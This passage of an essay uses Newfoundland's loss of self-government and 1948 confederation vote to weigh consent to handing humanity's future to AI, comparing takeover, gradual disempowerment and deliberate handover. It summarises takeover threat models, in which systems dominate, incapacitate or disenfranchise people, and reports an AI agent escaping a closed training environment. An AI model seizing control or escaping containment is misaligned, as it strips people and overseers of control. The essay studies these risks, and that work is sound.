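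In *Confederation as Conspiracy*, a review of Malone's book, Webb (2013) accepts most of the book's facts, including that the British and Canadian governments wanted union and did what they could behind the scenes to encourage it. He denies that anyone had hidden this from the public for half a century, since historians had already published the evidence. Neary, who had read the British records, concludes that "to influence is not to engineer". In his view, the British and Canadians put confederation before the voters but could not make the choice for them, and the British had plans ready for restoring responsible government if voters chose it.

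Both sides therefore agree on much of what officials did, but they disagree about whether a choice can be voluntary when powerful outsiders have arranged it. Anyone who proposes handing control to AI will face the same question.

### What a valid handover needs

A people's consent to giving up self-government seems to need at least five things. Voters need real alternatives, accurate information and freedom from pressure, which are close to what Dutch law requires when a patient asks to die. Somebody must also count the votes fairly, because a group has no single will. The people should also be able to reverse the decision, because, unlike the patient, they live on after it.

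Newfoundland's voters could have rejected confederation, but the people who wanted them to choose it also decided how attractive the alternatives would be. British officials believed that voters would overwhelmingly choose self-government if it came with money, and voters did not know that anyone had drawn up a plan for this. Britain was not obliged to pay, and its Treasury really was short of money. Neary adds that the plan would have restricted Newfoundland more than becoming a province did. So this condition was partly met. It would be much harder to meet if an AI company offered people cures and wealth in exchange for control, when it could have provided many of the cures without the control.

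The voters were well informed. FitzGerald says that few people missed the nightly broadcasts of the Convention's debates. Delegates considered Canada's draft terms from 20 November 1947 to 16 January 1948, according to Heritage Newfoundland and Labrador's *The Newfoundland National Convention, 1946-1948*. *Will Confederation Carry the Day*, a talk for the Newfoundland Historical Society, argues that voters made informed, if self-interested, decisions and were not easily swayed by prejudice and hysteria. Many wanted Canada's welfare state. Active History's *Newfoundland’s 1948 Referendum* (2018) explains that the promise of it appealed especially to mothers, while opponents of confederation mostly offered patriotism.

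Newfoundland's voters did not know how closely London and Ottawa were cooperating, which would have helped them judge the advice they were getting. They also voted before an appointed delegation, dominated by supporters of confederation, negotiated the final terms of union. People voting to hand over control of humanity's future might likewise approve a draft and leave the details to its keenest supporters.

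The case looks weakest on freedom from pressure. No troops appeared and nobody threatened the voters, but FitzGerald found that Smallwood's campaign received Canadian money, and that in the second campaign his side worked with the governor and the commissioners, who were then governing the country. The campaign also turned sectarian. The Catholic archbishop's newspaper opposed union, so the confederates persuaded the Orange Association, a Protestant society, to warn its members against Catholic influence. Heritage Newfoundland and Labrador's *The 1948 Referendums* records that opponents replied with posters reading "Confederation Means British Union With French Canada."

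Confederation won by 6,989 votes, so it would have lost if 3,495 of its supporters had voted the other way. Influence that changed the minds of one voter in forty would have been enough to decide the result, so Neary's distinction between influencing and engineering does not settle the matter. Nobody can say whether the governor's help or the Canadian money had that much effect, and this uncertainty is a reason to keep the people who will benefit from a handover out of the campaign for it.

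On the present evidence the count was fair. Neary wrote that nobody had produced "a shred of evidence" for rumours of a dishonest count. FitzGerald mentions electoral irregularities, which is a milder charge than fixing the result. The Independent's *An “unruly and prodigal child” (Part 2)*, which is sympathetic to Malone, seems right to argue that talk of rigging distracts from better criticisms of how Britain and Canada behaved.

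Even a fair count does not settle how large a majority such a change should require. By FitzGerald's figures, almost 85 per cent of the electorate voted in July, so about 44 per cent of all eligible voters chose confederation. The country was also divided by region. On the Avalon Peninsula, which includes St John's, 66 per cent voted for responsible government, while 70 per cent in the other districts voted for confederation. An equally narrow majority for a worldwide handover would bind billions of people who had voted against it.

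Newfoundlanders have an imperfect way to regain independence. They can elect a provincial government that wants it and hold a referendum on leaving Canada. Quebec held such referendums in 1980 and 1995. In 1998 Canada's Supreme Court ruled that a province may not leave unilaterally, but that the rest of the country would have to negotiate after a clear vote to leave.

### Where the comparison fails

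Newfoundlanders gave up their country when they joined Canada in 1949, but they could again elect their own legislature. They also sent members to the parliament in Ottawa, where other human beings with much the same interests voted alongside them. Neary thinks the province's premiers had more freedom than an independent government under British financial control would have had. Humans who handed control to AI systems might have no vote at all. They would join a larger electorate only if the AI systems had an assembly and gave humans seats in it.

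The suspension of self-government in 1934 is therefore a closer parallel to a handover than the referendums are. An elected body gave power to appointed experts because it believed it could not manage by itself, and everyone expected to take the power back.

| Condition | Suspension in 1934 | Union with Canada in 1948 |
|---|---|---|
| Real alternatives | Hardly met | Partly met |
| Information | Partly met | Mostly met |
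| Freedom from pressure | Not met | Partly met |
| Fair counting | No popular vote | Met, on present evidence |
| A way back | Promised but never defined | Elections, and possibly secession |

In 1934 Newfoundland was under pressure from its debts. Its alternatives were poor because Canada did not want it. Canada's finance minister told the head of the royal commission that the island would become "another Ireland", always grumbling and wanting something.

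The last row matters most for AI. The British kept their promise in a sense, since Newfoundlanders eventually decided their own future. But British officials decided when the country was ready, how people would express their wishes and what the ballot would offer, and by then they had financial reasons to prefer one answer. According to Heritage Newfoundland and Labrador's *Why did Confederation Win?*, most Newfoundlanders in 1946 probably still expected a return to responsible government, and Britain controlled events because the country had no democratic institutions. A handover "until humanity is ready to govern itself again" would have the same flaw if the AI systems decided when humanity was ready. People can rely on a way back to self-government only if they can use it without their rulers' help.

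The officials' phrase about "natural destiny" should also make us wary of appeals to inevitability. Both governments had made union more likely by refusing to pay for any alternative. People who call a succession inevitable while working to bring it about are partly describing their own plans. Even a correct prediction would not remove the need to ask the people affected. Newfoundland's independence would have ended eventually, since no state lasts forever, but that would not have justified the British in skipping the referendum.

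### Mill on selling oneself into slavery

Suppose a worldwide vote met all the conditions except the last, so that a well-informed humanity freely chose a handover that nobody could reverse. An argument by the philosopher J. S. Mill suggests this consent would still be invalid.

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill holds that society may interfere with people's choices only to prevent harm to others. He then has to explain why the law should refuse to enforce a contract by which a man sells himself as a slave. Mill answers that being allowed to give up one's freedom "is not freedom". He argues that we respect a man's choices for the sake of his liberty, and that selling himself defeats this purpose because he gives up any use of his liberty after that single act.

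Mill's argument applies when a person gives up the freedom to make later choices. It does not rule out other choices that cannot be undone, such as having a child or agreeing to an amputation, because someone who has lost a leg can still decide what to do next.

Mill's argument against enforcing a contract to sell oneself into slavery is easier to defend when applied to a generation than to one man. If the man harms only himself, refusing to enforce his contract looks like the paternalism Mill opposes elsewhere, as critics have pointed out. A generation that permanently gives up self-government also gives away the liberty of those who voted against it and of everyone born later. Mill's ordinary principle about harm to others is then enough to justify objecting, and the special argument about slavery is hardly necessary.

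A supporter of the handover could reply that life under AI direction would not be slavery. People might still choose their work, friends and religion, and lose only their say in collective decisions, over which most of them already have little influence. This is a fair point about daily life, but a slave whose master lets him do as he likes is still a slave, because the master can change his mind. Perhaps engineers could build a system that could never change how it treated people. People would then depend on a rule written before the handover, and could not correct it if it turned out to be bad.

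In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), Mill accepts that a free nation in extreme need may give a dictator absolute power for a time, but only if the dictator uses all of it to remove the obstacles that keep the nation from freedom. The Commission of Government looks poor by this standard. It carried out useful reforms, but after eight years Attlee found that it had done nothing to prepare the country to govern itself. A temporary handover to AI would pass the test only if the systems used the period to make people better able to take over again, rather than just looking after them.

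Humanity's eventual end makes no difference to Mill's argument. A man of eighty who sells himself into slavery loses fewer years of liberty than a man of twenty, but both contracts are void because each man gives up all the liberty he has left.

### People who cannot vote

On the night the National Convention rejected Smallwood's motion, a delegate named Keough told his colleagues that posterity would not need to judge them, because by voting "we shall have passed a verdict for posterity upon ourselves" (record of the Newfoundland National Convention, 1948). The people most affected by such a vote have not yet been born, so they cannot agree to it.

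Contractualism seems designed for this problem because it is a moral theory that concerns what we can justify to each person. In the version developed by the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon, an act is wrong if it breaks principles for general conduct that nobody could reasonably reject. Only individuals' own reasons count as grounds for rejecting a principle, so nobody can reject one merely because it would make the world as a whole go worse.

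Finneron-Burns has applied the theory to extinction. Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) set out her argument in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*.

1. To wrong people is to fail to take their interests into account.
2. A principle burdens only people who did, do or will actually exist.
3. If we follow a principle that allows us not to create someone, that person never exists to bear a burden.
4. So we do not wrong merely possible people by failing to create them.

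She still thinks causing extinction is wrong, but because of what it does to people who exist, such as killing them early. If everyone alive freely agreed to let humanity die out, and this harmed no one, her view would give little reason to object.

A handover that people survived would differ from extinction, because on Finneron-Burns's account future people count if they will exist. Someone born into a world under AI direction would have a legitimate complaint, even if they would never have existed without the handover and so had lost nothing by it. Finneron-Burns accepts that we can wrong people without harming them if we ignore the interests of a standpoint that somebody may occupy, and living under rulers whom nobody can remove is such a standpoint. Her theory may therefore provide substantial reasons against an irreversible handover, though it provides few against a painless and unanimous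 extinction.

Even a large majority of the living cannot consent on behalf of later generations. They can, however, preserve later generations' ability to make the decision again. People born in Newfoundland after 1949 never voted on union with Canada, but they can vote in Canadian elections and campaign to leave. Reversibility therefore guards against mistakes and also lets later generations give or refuse their own consent.

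Beard and Kaczmarek think that merely possible people may have claims. They draw on the philosopher Derek Parfit's last paper, which distinguishes what is good for someone from what is better for them. Existence cannot be *better* for a person than never existing, since there would have been nobody to be worse off, but a happy life can still be *good* for the person who lives it. They argue that Finneron-Burns considers only burdens, though failing to benefit someone can also neglect their interests. Most people think that creating a child for a life of misery would wrong her. If a miserable life can give her a complaint, it seems arbitrary to say that a happy life can never give a reason to create someone.

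The cases are less alike than this suggests, because the miserable child exists and can complain about what we did, while the happy child we never create cannot. Beard and Kaczmarek say we should consider the happy child's reasons in the outcome where she exists and is glad of it. Someone who believes we owe justification only to actual people will not accept this, and the two philosophers concede that their arguments cannot force contractualists to change their view.

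Beard and Kaczmarek have a better answer to another worry, the problem of moral paralysis, which Finneron-Burns raises in a footnote. Almost everything we do affects who is conceived, so if every possible person had a full claim to exist, nearly every act would be wrong. They reply that claims to be created may be weaker than the claims of people who exist anyway to be made better off. This avoids the paralysis, but it also means that claims to be created could be outweighed when living people have a great deal to gain.

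Humanity's eventual end makes little difference to either account. If merely possible people have no claims, it does not matter how many of them there could have been. If they do have claims, the end limits how many people have them but does not weaken any person's claim. People living under AI direction would have the same complaint whether it lasted a century or a million years, though fewer people would have it if it lasted a century.

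### What the living owe the dead

Past people cannot vote either. Kaczmarek and Beard hold that ending humanity would wrong people who made sacrifices for it. Their principle, restated in *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, is that if someone goes beyond their duty and makes a great sacrifice, reasonably judging that it will allow another person to achieve a greater good, the other person wrongs them by failing to promote that good.

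In their example, Michael gives part of his liver to Jeff, a stranger, and shortens his own life by ten years. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies of cirrhosis four months later. Most people feel that Jeff has wronged Michael as well as himself.

Finneron-Burns, in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021), doubts that such duties extend very far. She imagines giving her neighbours a million dollars in the hope that they will pay for their children's education, but they spend it on a new kitchen. She thinks they have betrayed no trust because they never agreed to anything, and that we likewise have no agreement with the dead. Kaczmarek and Beard reply that the neighbours do act against reasons the gift created, but may be justified because giving up the kitchen would be a sacrifice of their own. They say that nobody can oblige others to give up more than they gave up themselves.

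She also objects that the argument needs a point at which a sacrifice becomes worthwhile, and that it is unclear where that point lies. They answer that there is no such point. A sacrifice becomes more worthwhile the more good comes of it, and its beneficiaries always have some reason to add to that good, though other reasons may outweigh this one.

She also questions whether creating happy people benefits anyone. They point out that we are grateful to those who prevented a nuclear war in the Cold War, such as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov. Many of us would never have been born if the war had happened, so we are not better off than we would have been, yet our gratitude does not seem misplaced. Their argument requires only that such lives would be good, so that preventing them could make earlier sacrifices less worthwhile, and does not depend on a duty to create happy people.

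Kaczmarek and Beard do not give the dead a veto. They say that people who leave unfinished business to others should expect those others to respond to moral reasons, not to their benefactors' wishes. Newfoundland raised its own regiment in the First World War, and most of its men who attacked at Beaumont-Hamel on the morning of 1 July 1916 were killed or wounded. Some of the dead might have hated the thought of their country becoming a province. But if union gave their grandchildren pensions, schools and a vote, the voters of 1948 could reasonably claim to have made good use of what the soldiers had left them.

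People who struggled for self-government itself would have a stronger complaint about a handover to AI. They made it possible for us to decide for ourselves, and we would be using that power once, to give it up. Prosperity under AI direction would not make up for that, because they went to prison for self-government.

Humanity's eventual end would not excuse us to the dead who made sacrifices for us. Jeff was going to die one day, with or without a new liver, but that was no defense to Michael. The end does limit our duty to the dead. If the Earth became so hot that keeping a society going required its members to give up more than earlier people had given up for them, they would no longer owe it to the dead to continue.

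## Losing control to AI without a decision

Newfoundland's voters had a ballot, but humanity could stop directing its history without being asked, either because AI systems seized control or because people gradually gave it up without meaning to. Human control has to end one day anyway, so it might seem trivial whether people chose to end it. We can test that by keeping the date the same and changing only the way control ends.

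### Conquest

Dung, in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, gives a common reason for expecting AI systems to seize control. Disempowering humanity would help a system achieve many different goals, because people could no longer interfere. A system whose goals differed from ours would therefore try to do it, and if it were capable enough by 2100, humanity would lose power by then. But such a system might not try if it expected to fail or had been trained never to attempt it.

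AI could take over without killing anyone. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) summarizes three mechanisms that Bales describes in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*. AI systems might dominate people by exercising power over them, incapacitate them by putting the things they want out of reach, or disenfranchise them by playing the key role in deciding humanity's future. Disenfranchisement alone would stop humanity from directing its own history, even if everyone stayed rich and nobody gave them orders.

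Even if human control will end eventually, that gives an AI no right to end it by conquest. When the Roman general Scipio Aemilianus destroyed Carthage in 146 BC, he wept and recited Homer's lines about the fall of Troy, because he expected Rome to fall too, as it did some six centuries later. But the fact that all states eventually fall did not excuse the Romans for selling Carthage's survivors into slavery.

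It is harder to say who the conqueror would be. If the AI systems could understand and respond to moral reasons, people could blame them. If they were unconscious tools, people would have a complaint against the builders, even if the builders hadn't wanted a takeover. In the same way, people downstream of a dam that fails have a complaint against an engineer who ignored warnings about it.

### How drift works

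*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humanity could lose control without a hostile AI or a sudden advance. Firms, states and citizens each delegate more to AI for their own reasons, and each has more reason to do so as others do the same.

A firm that has humans check every decision will be slower than competitors that don't. A human expert needs years of training, whereas a firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing. Employers also face wage, safety and tax rules for human workers that have few equivalents for AI. If people expect machines to take over a job soon, they stop training for it, which leaves fewer humans to hire.

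States compete too, so a government that keeps humans in charge of its defence may fall behind one that doesn't. AI officials would work around the clock. If engineers could control them, they would not take bribes, build their own following or refuse orders on grounds of conscience, which would appeal to rulers who want to stay in power.

Citizens delegate to AI for more personal reasons. AI companions can supply something like the unlimited patience and affection that most people cannot get from other humans. As more conversation and entertainment passes through AI, people who avoid it miss more of what everyone else is doing. Even before AI works on its own, people may have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that if such teams win because they are efficient, but their work reflects human values less well, important work could move away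 from those values while humans still take part in it.

None of this would matter much if people kept their influence over the institutions that used AI. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways people have this influence now. People steer institutions deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They also have influence because firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. States that live off oil revenue already have less need to listen to their citizens. If most tax came from AI profits, many more states could be in that position.

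A remedy in one area can make things worse in another. A government could tax AI companies and share out the money to protect people's incomes. But citizens would then depend on the state for their living just when the state no longer depended on them for revenue.

People can also lose control of a decision while formally making it. In May 2026, Starbucks Korea promoted a tumbler it called a "tank" on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, with a slogan that many people took as mockery of the country's democracy movement. As Chin and colleagues recount, the company's investigation traced the slogan to a generative AI tool. Seven people had approved the promotion in four stages, some without opening the attachments, and someone reportedly added the slogan later without seeking approval for it.

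### Ten firms

An example with invented numbers shows how a group can reach an outcome that none of its members wanted. Ten firms must each decide whether to delegate their decisions to AI. A firm that delegates gains 2, but each delegation also costs each of the ten firms 0.5, perhaps because customers earn less or because markets and laws gradually stop suiting human managers.

| Other firms that delegate | Result for a firm that delegates | Result for a firm that does not |
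|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 0 |
| Three | 0 | −1.5 |
| All nine | −3 | −4.5 |

Delegating leaves a firm better off by 1.5 whatever the others do, because it gains 2 and its own share of the cost is 0.5. So all ten choose to delegate, and each finishes with 2 − (10 × 0.5), or −3. Every firm would have voted against this result, since each would have finished with 0 if none had delegated.

The outcome depends on the number of firms. If there were only three, all of them could delegate and each would still gain 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. A single owner of all ten would never delegate, because each delegation would gain 2 and cost 5.

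Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, reach similar results in a full economic model. A firm that replaces a worker with AI keeps the whole saving, but the worker then spends less, and all the firms in the market share that loss. In one illustration, AI does a task for 30 per cent of the wage, workers spend half their income in the market, and 30 per cent of lost pay is replaced from other sources. Firms in a very competitive market then automate twice as much as would be best for them as a group. Each firm can foresee the loss and still does better by automating.

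In this model, neither a universal basic income nor a tax on profits changes each firm's reason to automate, though the basic income raises living standards. Voluntary agreements fail because each firm gains by breaking them. Of the remedies compared, only a tax on each automated task removes the problem completely. In the ten-firm example, a tax of more than 1.5 on each delegation would be enough. The model is about lost customers, though, not about who directs history. If displaced workers moved into better-paid jobs, it would imply that firms automate too little.

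The example is also bleaker than it has to be, because the firms choose only once. If they faced the same choice every year, each could hold back for as long as the others did, and threaten to delegate for good if any of them delegated. A firm that broke the arrangement would gain 1.5 in the first year and lose 3 in every later one, so the threat would deter any firm that valued next year at least a third as much as this one. But this would work only if every firm noticed a violation promptly and a single year's lead was too small to win the whole market.

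In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that accounts of drift leave out politics. They include the feedback that speeds the process up but not the feedback that slows it down, so in them societies slide towards disaster without organized opposition. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door and people deciding whether to go through it. This is a good reason to doubt that drift is inevitable, and Kulveit and colleagues also think people can still intervene. But resistance has to change the incentives, because a firm that completely trusted the other nine firms and shared their fears would still gain 1.5 by delegating.

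### Whom drift wrongs

In the trial of John Bodkin Adams, Devlin asked the jury to look for an act and an intention. In an account of humanity drifting into losing control to AI, managers, officials and lonely people act, but they intend to win a contract, catch a tax cheat or have somebody to talk to, not to give up control. It may therefore seem that nobody does anything wrong.

In the example, a firm that delegates gains 1.5 and the other nine lose 4.5 in total, so it cannot excuse itself by saying that its choice makes no difference. It can more plausibly say that the others are doing the same to it and that it would go under if it alone held back. If all ten delegate, they have little reason to blame one another, like drivers stuck in a traffic jam.

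Other people have stronger complaints. A firm that held out would lose more than any other firm. People who own no firm would bear some of the loss without having had a choice or a gain of 2 to offset it. Later generations would be born under rulers they could not remove.

The philosopher Iris Marion Young used the term "structural injustice" for harms that many people produce together through ordinary, permitted behaviour. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) summarizes Maeve McKeown's refinement of the idea, in which a structural injustice is avoidable if powerful agents could change the structure but don't, and deliberate if they could change it but keep it going for their own gain. McKeown holds them morally responsible in both cases.

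This seems the best account of who wrongs the victims of drift. A government that could charge firms for delegating but does nothing would be responsible for an avoidable injustice, and an AI company that lobbied against the charge to protect its sales would be responsible for a deliberate one. Neither could defend itself by saying that human control would have ended some day, because people would be complaining about a structure that somebody had the power to change at the time.

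But governments are in much the same position as the ten firms. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if some countries give up the benefits of AI to protect their citizens' influence, the strongest economies may be in the countries whose people have the least influence. Perhaps no single government can stop drift, but governments could still stop it together. Each would then owe its own citizens, and those of other countries, a serious attempt at an agreement.

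### Nobody voted for farming

People in several parts of the world took up farming over thousands of years without a collective decision, and none of them planned the kings, taxes and cities that followed. If history has always unfolded this way, humans may have no control over it to lose. Chin and colleagues cite a writer who argues that we cannot lose control of AI because we never had it. They accept much of this argument about humanity as a whole, which has no central authority or explicit objectives and whose goals emerge from what billions of people do.

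But people can author their history without planning it together. Nobody planned the English language, yet its speakers made the changes in it. If machines began to decide how people spoke, the speakers would lose something, even though they had never decided together how to speak.

Earlier drift also left people able to change course, because the institutions it produced still needed them. Kulveit and colleagues point out that this gave people some influence even over very bad institutions. After the Black Death, English landowners were so short of workers that peasants could demand higher wages, and Parliament could not hold pay down for long. Plenty of people had no say at all in how they lived, and it would be wrong to say they directed their own history. But the planters of Saint-Domingue depended on the people they enslaved, who rose up in 1791 and founded Haiti in 1804. Rulers who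 needed no labour and had machines for an army would be much harder to overthrow.

Sometimes people have even changed course together. Chin and colleagues give the example of the ozone layer. Scientists saw that it was thinning, governments agreed to ban the chemicals responsible, and the layer began to recover.

Defenders of this reply should concede that earlier drift could be irreversible. Once farming had let populations grow, hunting and gathering could no longer feed them. But people could still decide later questions, such as who should own the land and whether to abolish serfdom. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly counts surviving humans as permanently disempowered only if they lose meaningful influence and have no realistic means of ever regaining it. Depending on machines, or delegating to them for a while, is not enough.

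Whether people have realistic means of taking back control depends on practical matters, such as whether anyone still knows how to do the work. The payments company Klarna replaced much of its customer-service workforce with an AI assistant, which handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month. Service later got worse, the chief executive admitted that cost-cutting had gone too far, and the company promised to hire people again. It could do so because people still knew how to do the job. If a society delegated its courts or its army to AI for fifty years, there might be nobody left who knew how to run them.

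### Three endings on one date

Suppose that on 1 January 2086 AI systems begin to direct history permanently, and that they look after everyone equally well from then on. In one version, they seized control the night before. In another, nobody can say when people lost control, but by that morning no vote, strike or boycott can change anything important. In the third, humans agreed to it in a worldwide vote that was as informed and free as anyone could make it. The table compares the three versions.

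| | Force | Drift | Handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of human control lost | Same | Same | Same |
| Agreement by people alive in 2086 | None | To separate steps, not to the result | Given by most of them |
| Chance to object beforehand | Little or none | Only if somebody notices in time | Full |
| Who answers for it | The AI systems, if they are moral agents, and their builders | Whoever could have stopped it | The people who chose it |
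| Complaint of people born in 2100 | They cannot govern themselves | They cannot govern themselves | They cannot govern themselves |

People lose the same number of years in all three versions and leave the same science unfinished, so if one version is worse than another, the reason must be how humanity loses control. Somebody who counts only welfare will find no difference, provided that the seizure was painless. Most other people will think that conquest is worse than a valid handover, because the conquerors overrode the wishes of everyone alive. They would think so whether humanity had a billion years left or a hundred, so this wrong does not depend on when humanity loses control.

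How humanity stops directing its history matters less to people born later, because even a fair vote would not count as their consent. Someone born in 2100 would have the same complaint after any of the three endings.

Drift is less of an affront than conquest because nobody set out to overrule anyone, but in some ways it would leave people in a worse position. A conquered people knows what has happened to it and can teach its children to want their country back. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that after drift, citizens might go on voting while AI systems in practice made the decisions. People who believed they still governed themselves would have no reason to try to recover control.

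English land law once allowed something similar on a small scale. A squatter who occupied land for twelve years could become its owner without the original owner noticing. Since 2003, a squatter on registered land has had to apply for ownership after ten years. The Land Registry then writes to the owner, who can normally object and keep the land by acting within two years. Owners who ignore the letter can still lose their land, but they have had a chance to decide.

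Outside the example, how humanity stops directing its own history will usually also affect when it does. People who hand over control on purpose can choose to wait, but nobody chooses when a conquest happens or when a gradual loss of control becomes complete.

### Proposals to decide

In November 2026 several powerful people tried to make keeping human control a deliberate decision. EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026) reports an interview in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that control could pass to AI by accident or by design. He and the company's president, Greg Brockman, agreed that handing it over would be a "terrible idea". Twelve days later they published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for "deliberate choices" about the world we want to build and for preserving humanity's control over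 its future.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI proposes that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become compared with people. The companies could raise the limits as safety methods and human abilities improved, but would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, and basing the first limit on whether people could still monitor what models do. In the proposal, OpenAI does not say where that limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

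OpenAI's account of its position closely resembles the ten-firm example. It says it halted work on its strongest models in September when an AI agent broke out of a closed training environment, and that it did so "at a real competitive cost". It wants shared rules so that cautious companies do not fall behind. But if nobody checks or enforces a shared rule, each company can still gain 1.5 by breaking it.

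Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a "speed limit" on AI development the same day. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that the company put off training its next model by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Anthropic adopted these modest delays without waiting for its rivals.

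The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, also warned that day that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He asked nations to accept the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants it to agree a "Manchester Compact". Under it, people would have to be able to tell when AI was going wrong and step in, developers would report risks and incidents, independent experts would check their work, and the technology would serve the public and be kept from bad actors. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) adds that Britain's AI Security Institute found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will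 work on more powerful systems.

People who inherit control can give it up later if they have good reason to, but they could not take it back after a permanent handover. A promise that humans will always keep control is therefore less open than a handover to the complaint that one generation is deciding for all the others.

These proposals would do more to prevent a conquest than to prevent drift. Limits on superintelligence would not stop firms and governments from delegating to the AI they already have, and Chin and colleagues argue that people can lose control to systems far below that level. People could also lose control over history while keeping control over every AI system. In the example of the ten firms, each firm's machines did what it asked. Every AI system could do the same, and switch off when told to, while the owners kept delegating because their rivals did.

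Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring drift directly. Governments could track what share of major company decisions AI systems make, how much AI spends without supervision, and how far courts and lawmakers rely on it. If a compact required governments to put the question to voters once such figures reached a set level, humanity would get a warning and a chance to object, roughly as a landowner does from the Land Registry's letter.
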